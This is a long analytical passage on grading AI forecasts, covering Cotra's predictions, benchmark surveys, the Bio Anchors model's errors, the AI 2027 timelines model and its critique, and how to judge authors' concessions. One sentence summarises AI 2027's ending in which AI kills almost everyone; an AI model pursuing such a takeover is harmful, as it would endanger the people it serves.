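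A forecaster can underestimate a benchmark and also overestimate what AI does in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. For September, the projected horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The post also discusses objections to the comparison, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Cotra's January forecast was still too low, because she was forecasting METR's measure. But her admission shows only that she underestimated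 progress on well-specified software tasks. Given these findings, a reader can't assume that she underestimated everything else by as much.

Another forecast from the same January post has held up well. Cotra predicted that the top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and two newer models now lead the index.

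### Ten yes-or-no forecasts

In January Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026) on 13 August.

| Task | Her probability | Her verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
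| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not done, though possible this year |
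| Make an outstanding text game or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |

Cotra's ambiguous forecast about a mathematics paper is the most instructive entry. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems when she announced on social media that her forecast had been beaten. Several people replied that the agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves. Her January wording had specified a paper, so the forecast was technically still unresolved. But she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and she decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit".

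Such decisions can change the score a lot. A forecast of 80% or 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it comes out on the expected side and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the seven clearer verdicts stand and only the party, the video and the paper are open, her average could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.22. She expected to get eight out of ten right, which would give 0.16, so the three judgement calls could make her score much better than she expected or somewhat worse.

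Cotra graded her forecasts with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and checked their answers. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. In August she quoted her Slay the Spire forecast as a comparison with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, but the copy of the January post on the Effective Altruism Forum doesn't mention 50 hours. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result here, because the agents were far below that level, but it could in a closer case.

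Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The Brier score doesn't measure this, because an event in May counts the same as one in December. She gave two reasons against simply raising her odds of more extreme outcomes. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. And in January, people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI, so she already expected more than they did.

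When she scored her predictions for 2025, she found that she had been too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. She had been much too low on the revenue of AI companies, predicting about $17 billion a year when the figure turned out to be $30.5 billion. This record doesn't fit the "again" in the title of her March review, which suggests that she always predicts too low. She says she felt she had underestimated benchmarks in earlier years, but she hadn't registered clear predictions then, so nobody can check.

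### Earlier forecasts of mathematics benchmarks

The best-known underestimates date from 2021, when the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

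Steinhardt published the comparison in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), where he also reported a miss of his own. When the forecasts arrived in 2021, he thought the 2025 figure for MATH was surprisingly high and wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. Because he had put that in writing, readers could see that he had been further off than the forecasters he was reviewing.

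In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute's later review reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and subject experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores 3.8 and 2.5. Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite their forecasting records. Both also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but these three errors count for less than three separate failures because all the questions depend heavily on how well language models reason.

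### The 2025 survey, and forecasts that ran too high

Respondents to the AI Digest survey in late 2024 predicted benchmark results better. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely. Half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so a reader might have expected all their forecasts to be too high.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
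|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
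| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Dividing the expected change by the actual change makes it easier to compare misses on different scales. On Cybench, forecasters expected a rise of 27 points, a little over half the actual rise of 47. They expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, and it grew about 6.5 times.

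Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's sales from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so the results don't favour either group's timelines.

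Biology experts made a similar error to the one on OpenAI's ratings. Epoch AI cites a separate study in which they and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with little training carry out biological work.

Overestimates are easy to miss because nothing dramatic happens when an expected advance fails to arrive. Readers who collect only underestimates will think AI forecasters are more one-sided than they are. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited an overestimate of his own. He had thought there were fairly good arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the fast scenario was too high by a factor of about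 3.5. He had called that scenario plausible, not his central forecast, and we can't tell how badly he did because he gave no probability.

### Who does the grading

In the AI Digest survey, the organisers decided the outcomes, so forecasters could not grade their own forecasts leniently. Outside graders make mistakes too. The organisers supplied the outdated revenue figure, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

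Self-grading is harder to trust when the forecast is a story. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year up to 2026. He gave few numbers and no probabilities for most events, so we can't apply either of the scores above. In Asterisk, he went through the essay with Clara Collier, who calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

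His successes are impressive. He expected companies to spend over $100 million on training models by 2023 and to earn it back. He predicted that by 2025 developers would have lost interest in simply making models bigger, and would instead let them run for longer before answering, in organised groups he called "bureaucracies". That is a fair description of reasoning models and AI agents. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

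He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected companies to train AI agents by having them play games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research problems. His largest error was predicting a wave of AI propaganda that would split Americans into separate internets by political side. Some of his numbers were too low, such as his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026.

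Collier's questions changed the grading. When she suggested that he had been too optimistic about the physical world, such as how fast companies could build chip factories, he answered that he had, if anything, underestimated how widely people would use AI. She pointed out that she had asked about something else. He then said that the factories were only one case and that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. On propaganda, he first said he had "basically missed this", then suggested that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. A written self-review could have stopped there, but he went on to say that he was probably wrong overall.

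Outsiders sometimes judge a forecast more leniently than the forecaster does. One reader commented that Kokotajlo had been right about propaganda after all, because chatbots that flatter people and systems that choose what they see already shape opinion. The prediction in his essay was narrower, and a grader this lenient could find almost any vague forecast correct. A better test would be for someone who hasn't followed the debate to list the essay's claims and write down what would count as a hit for each before anyone looks at the outcomes. The grader could then do the same for other essays from 2021, since getting half the details right is impressive only if most informed people at the time would have got fewer right.

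## Finding which part of a published model failed: revised forecasts of transformative AI

Readers can learn from a score how far off a forecast was, but not why. If the forecaster has published the calculation behind a date, readers can look for the reason without waiting for the predicted event. They can compare each input with what has happened since, put in a better number and see how far the date moves. This matters for forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but researchers have already measured much of the growth in computing power that forecasters assumed in 2020.

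### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, was the landmark forecast of this kind in the early 2020s. It worked in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI.
2. Estimate how fast the *effective compute* available for training would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the work doubles the effective compute of the same chips.
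3. Work out when the available effective compute would reach the required amount.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, most of them based on biology. One compared the AI to a human brain. Another counted every calculation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23. Her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

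In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how Cotra's Bio Anchors report could get so much right and still forecast transformative AI about 20 years too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's version. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

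Part of the gap came from the amount of computation used. Both forecasters predicted company spending and the fall in chip prices well, but they did not account for companies running each training job for longer. The larger error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, so efficiency roughly tripled each year.

To see how much each error matters, suppose that in 2020 the required effective compute was a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) what was available. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the gap closes in 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

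| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures for computation and algorithms | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years. This calculation is only an illustration, since Cotra averaged over several requirements and got a later date. But the full calculation changes in a similar way. Davidson's median was 2043, and the same model gave 2030 when Crox used Epoch AI's figures.

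The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. Alexander notes that it fits what people in the field now expect, but they could be wrong too. Crox's check shows that an input was wrong and that the answer depended heavily on it, but it can't show that the corrected date is right.

Many critics had objected to a different part of the report, the evolutionary estimate, which looked especially strange because it ignored every animal except nematode worms as a rounding error. But Alexander finds that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. A blogger called nostalgebraist came closer to finding the error. His main objection was that the report depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which hasn't turned out to be the problem, but he added almost in passing that the figure for algorithms rested on a single paper.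 The oddest-looking part of a model may hardly affect the answer, and you can check by changing that part and rerunning the calculation.

### What an advance warning is worth

Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about", and that she expected many of them to want a different number.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which examined six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. It measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and found that the amount halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. She therefore assumed an improvement of 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving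 time of about 32 months. The 200% that Crox used corresponds to less than eight months.

Her forecast would have been too slow even without the adjustment, since halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68% a year. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in this input, and the paper's estimate accounts for the rest. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings.

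Cotra deserves some credit for the warning, which openly pointed readers to the part of the model that failed. Nostalgebraist, who quoted it, praised her openness and complained only that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

But the warning had little effect on her probabilities. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most plausible. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a later review that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for key inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had allowed for progress of anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, the date in the simple sum would have varied by nine years from this input alone. When a forecaster says that a number is shaky, readers should check whether the final range is wide enough to reflect that. If it isn't,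 the warning was honest but didn't improve the forecast.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Several technical supplements accompanied the scenario, including a model of when the first "superhuman coder" would appear. This term means an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

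The model had two versions. The simpler one started from METR's time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The best AI at the time had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The forecasters extended the trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic put that horizon at a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland put it at ten years. They also assumed that AI would speed up research as it improved. The more complex version estimated when AI would reach the top score on the RE-Bench research tasks, then added time for each ability that would still be missing. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler version gave a median of August 2027 and the more complex one gave December 2028.

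The result depended heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecasters put a weight of roughly 40% to 45% on growth faster than exponential, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

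### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. He pointed out that on the faster curve the AI's horizon could start at a nanosecond and still reach infinity on the same date. He thought the authors had given very little reason for choosing that curve. To show how much the choice mattered, he drew six defensible fits to METR's data, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

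He also found problems that didn't depend on anyone's view of the future. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI tools had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used estimates the forecasters had typed in for when AI would reach the top score. He also found that a graph they had shared widely as their prediction had not come from the model.

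The authors answered briefly that month and at length towards the end of the year. They traced the backwards result to a bug. Lifland had estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. The program filled in the values between by geometric interpolation, which makes research √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, times as fast at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the *extra* speed this way, which makes research 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, times as fast. Correcting the bug moved the median nine months later.

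The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. After they addressed all the faults the two had found, and a few they had found themselves, the simpler version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Someone who heard only about the nine-month bug would miss two-thirds of that 27-month shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In their first reply, they had written that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later added a note to the reply saying that the critique plausibly would.

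They kept the faster curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon. They also answered the nanosecond example by saying that a much weaker AI would presumably take longer over its first doublings, so changing the starting horizon without changing the doubling time is misleading. These are proper replies, but they are arguments about how AI will develop, not measurements, so this disagreement remains, although nobody disputes the bug.

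The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. Titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The authors answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the timelines model was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The story's date had come from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting.

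### A rebuilt model and an exaggerated retreat

In December 2025 the group replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model, which no longer used RE-Bench and gave more weight to research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the April model's.

Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. But 2027 had been the mode, the single most likely year. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and that other members of the team had later medians.

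The new dates came from a calculation that set every input to its median. The inputs were Lifland's because the website showed his by default. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was late 2029. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April, not the seven years a reader would get by subtracting 2027 from 2034.

Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in October 2026, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median was not 2027 when the scenario appeared, the 2034 date was for superintelligence and came from someone else's inputs, and the group had already published two newer forecasts by then.

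The authors accept part of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. Naming the scenario after its most likely year also contributed to the problem. When they wrote to the newspapers, only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong. To measure a revision, a reader needs the old and new figures for the same person, milestone and statistic.

### Four kinds of revision

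Forecasters can move a date in four ways, and the AI 2027 team has used all of them.

| Kind of revision | Example | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Correcting how the program filled in AI's effect on research speed (2025) | 9 months later |
| Changing an input | A shorter doubling time and an easier requirement (April 2026) | About a year and a half earlier |
| Changing the structure | Replacing the whole model (December 2025) | 3 to 5 years later |
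| Overriding the model | Lifland's personal median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, against December 2028 from the more complex version (April 2025) | More than a year later |

A program has a bug when it does not do what its author intended. Once someone has found a bug, the only question left to dispute is how many others remain.

A change to a model's input is only as well supported as the evidence for the new value. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Both were responding to new METR measurements, which anyone can look up. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling.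 So up to a third of his revision may have come from his impression of one AI model, which readers cannot check.

Changing a model's structure makes its old and new answers harder to compare, because the inputs no longer match. The group changed the structure again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full coding automation. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought that coding would be fully automated when it reached about 20, with the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

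All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and the authors said they felt somewhat more confident. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The same people had picked the numbers for every method, so the three estimates were not independent.

Overriding a model is the hardest kind of revision to check because there is no calculation to rerun, but it can still be sensible. In April 2025 Lifland set his own date later than the model's, partly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. It did, and correcting them moved the simpler version's forecast to within a few months of his own date of 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment. Three months later he expected an even more advanced AI in 2027.

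### Grading the scenario, and the surprise of November 2026

The team also compares actual AI progress with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, from February 2026, put the overall pace at 65% of the scenario's, meaning that AI takes ten months to make the progress the scenario fits into six and a half. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

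The 65% figure depends on how the predictions were combined. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The predictions also varied a lot in accuracy. In the story, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual result was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

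One of the grades is ambiguous because the time-horizon graph in the original scenario used a faulty formula. METR's measurements were moving at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. The forecast therefore looks either much too fast or almost exactly right, and readers need to know which line the grader used.

By August the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All the authors now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human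 research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had given that only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Their August model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a less than 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. They say the model was wrong and list possible reasons, but could not settle on one. For now they still use it but select only the runs that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. The new date therefore depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

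The new input may be partly at fault. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by the time of *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he had become less comfortable with it. He argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. In that case, AI would explain less of the acceleration. His explainer had attributed the acceleration to AI making researchers seven times as fast. He now calculates that, if this were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models.

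OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is only 10% to 12% faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not nearly as large as 1.7. He adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass top experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

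If he is right, the August model needs a smaller correction than its authors have conceded. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much computing power its experiments used over the past year.

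## Testing whether the conclusion depended on the conceded claim

Anyone can rerun a published model with a corrected number and see how far the predicted date moves. Most arguments about AI danger have no model to rerun, so readers have to work out whether an admitted error matters. The tone of the admission is little help, because people say they were completely wrong about details and sometimes concede their main premise in half a sentence.

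The test has five steps:

1. Write down the conclusion in the author's own words, with its probability if the author gave one.
2. List the claims that support it.
3. Mark the claim that the author has conceded.
4. Work out roughly how far the conclusion should move.
5. Compare that with how far the author has moved it.

Even the first step, identifying the conclusion, can be difficult. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A partly favourable review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, criticises them for switching between the claim in the title and a narrower one, "If anyone builds it (with techniques like those available today), everyone dies". New facts about today's neural networks bear directly on the narrower claim but may have little effect on the broader one, which covers every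 method that anyone might ever invent.

For the second step, it helps to ask about each claim whether the author would still have reason to believe the conclusion if that claim were false.

### Chains and separate routes

How much an admitted error should lower confidence in a conclusion depends on how the conclusion relies on its premises. Suppose it needs four premises, and a reader gives each an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If the author then admits a mistake that halves the chance of one premise, to 40%, the chance that all four are true also halves, to 20%.

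Now suppose that a second author has three independent arguments, each with a 40% chance of establishing the conclusion. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. If one argument fails completely, the other two still give 64%. The first author's conclusion should move much further than the second's, even though the first author only weakened one premise and the second lost a whole argument.

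Arguments that look independent often share a premise. Suppose three arguments for a conclusion each have a 40% chance of being right, because each relies on the same premise, which is 80% likely to be true, and on a separate step that is 50% likely to hold.

| Structure | Before | What the author concedes | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four premises, all needed, at 80% each | 41% | One premise falls to 40% | 20% |
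| Three independent routes at 40% each | 78% | One route fails completely | 64% |
| Three routes at 40% each that share a premise | 70% | The shared premise falls from 80% to 40% | 35% |

An author who says "I have other arguments" may belong in the second row or the third, and a reader can tell which only by checking what those arguments assume.

The percentages are the reader's own guesses, so the proportions matter more than the totals. A conclusion can still be true when an argument for it fails, because there may be other reasons to believe it. But when an author admits that a premise the argument needed was wrong and remains just as confident in the conclusion, it is fair to ask which other reasons support that confidence, and whether the author gave them before the mistake came to light.

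### A concession that moved the conclusion

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later led the foundation Open Philanthropy. He first heard the case for AI danger in 2007, and in 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how he went from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk.

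The longer write-up, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, sets out his old reasoning in enough detail to test. He had assumed that any important topic has a community of real experts. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he inferred that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish. He thought he knew what the objection was. A "tool" AI shows a person its answer, as a map program suggests a route, while an "agent" acts on its own. MIRI's supporters seemed to him to assume that future AI would consist of agents, and none could give him a good reason why.

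In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the risks, or were afraid of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete objections. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew a lot of praise when it appeared in 2014, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem in getting an AI's goals to match human values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. After reports from a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden objections didn't exist.

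He had treated the lack of expert support as the most important fact about MIRI, so losing that premise should have changed his conclusion substantially, and it did. In 2015 his organisation helped fund a round of AI safety research grants, and in 2016 he argued that the field was an outstanding opportunity for donors. He also changed the general rule behind the error, and now gives less weight to a lack of expert endorsements when he judges other strange-sounding ideas.

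Karnofsky's new view could still be wrong, as he says himself. Removing an objection to an argument doesn't prove the argument. He also had other reasons for changing his mind, including advances in machine learning that made agents look easier to build than he had thought. But a reader can see which premise failed and what he did about it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still lists the essay on its website.

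### Concessions that cost little

A *peripheral* concession, which is about a side issue or the wording, doesn't affect the author's conclusion because the conclusion never depended on the conceded claim. Collier criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, and many readers then told her they didn't understand her position. She called this "probably a rhetorical mistake on my part". She may well be right, but she hasn't given up any of her argument by saying so.

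In a *flattering* concession, the speaker admits to a fault that reflects well on them, such as having been too ambitious or too optimistic about other people. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had "resulted in (essentially) nothing" but still seemed to him "absolutely the right bet". He plainly admits that the project failed but not that anyone misjudged it, so a donor learns little about whether MIRI would choose differently next time.

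A *conditional* concession apologises for an error without admitting that there was one. In a footnote to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, a MIRI researcher says he might be a little angry and adds, "Sorry if any of that crept in". The condition does no harm here, because he is apologising only for his tone. But when someone writes "if I was wrong about the risk, I apologise", the reader still doesn't know whether the writer thinks they were wrong.

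Cotra conceded a lot when she called her forecasts "much too conservative", because she was forecasting timing. A writer who concludes that AI will be dangerous whenever it arrives could make the same admission without weakening that conclusion. Branwen's defence of Yudkowsky, that he was wrong about neural networks mainly in his timing, therefore protects the case for AI danger but not Yudkowsky's reputation for knowing which technology to watch.

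Finally, an author can *blame circumstances*. In a section of his essay on how far he was at fault for his old views, Karnofsky wrote that "it took the weight of new evidence to get me to update". He found no sign that he had been stubborn or had missed an obvious fallacy, though he admitted that he had no good way to check. He did grant, as most authors would not, that many people had educated themselves better than he had with a similar amount of effort.

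None of these forms is dishonest, and an admission that takes one of them still needs to be tested. Karnofsky's main admission could look like a flattering one, since his mistake was to credit the experts with better reasons than they had, but his conclusion depended on that mistake.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics and went back to the experts when the outcomes were in. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how those who "get it wrong" defend their beliefs. Tetlock identified five defences:

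1. The conditions I attached to the forecast never came about, so nobody has tested it.
2. Something from outside, which my theory doesn't cover, interfered.
3. It almost happened.
4. It hasn't happened yet, but it will.
5. Politics is so unpredictable that a failed forecast doesn't count against my theory.

In 1988, for example, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later pointed to the hardliners' coup attempt in 1991, which they said had nearly succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue. They tended to say that it would have continued if two exceptional men, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had not led the two sides.

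Experts who had been more confident used more of these defences. Those who used them heavily tended to keep their confidence in their theories after the forecasts failed, while the others tended to lower it. Tetlock warned against treating every defence as an excuse, because any of them can be correct, as when a coup really did come close to succeeding.

One test is to look at how the same person treats forecasts that came true. Tetlock found that people accept "it almost went the other way" when this rescues their theory and reject it when it threatens the theory. A forecaster who claims to have been almost right about failed forecasts should also be willing to admit that some of the successful ones almost failed.

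Tetlock also asked experts about turning points in history, such as whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking airfields and radar stations. This question was awkward for experts who believed that other countries always combine to stop a state that grows too strong. Across such questions, the most common defence was to grant that events might have gone differently for a while but insist that other forces would eventually have led to the same outcome. An author who admits an error but says it doesn't change the conclusion is using the same kind of defence.

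### Protecting the core of a theory

Sometimes that move is good science. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that every large scientific theory has a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of extra assumptions that connect the core to observations. When an observation doesn't fit, scientists change the belt and keep the core. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory implied. They kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that spot. They later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's motion, but nobody ever found it.

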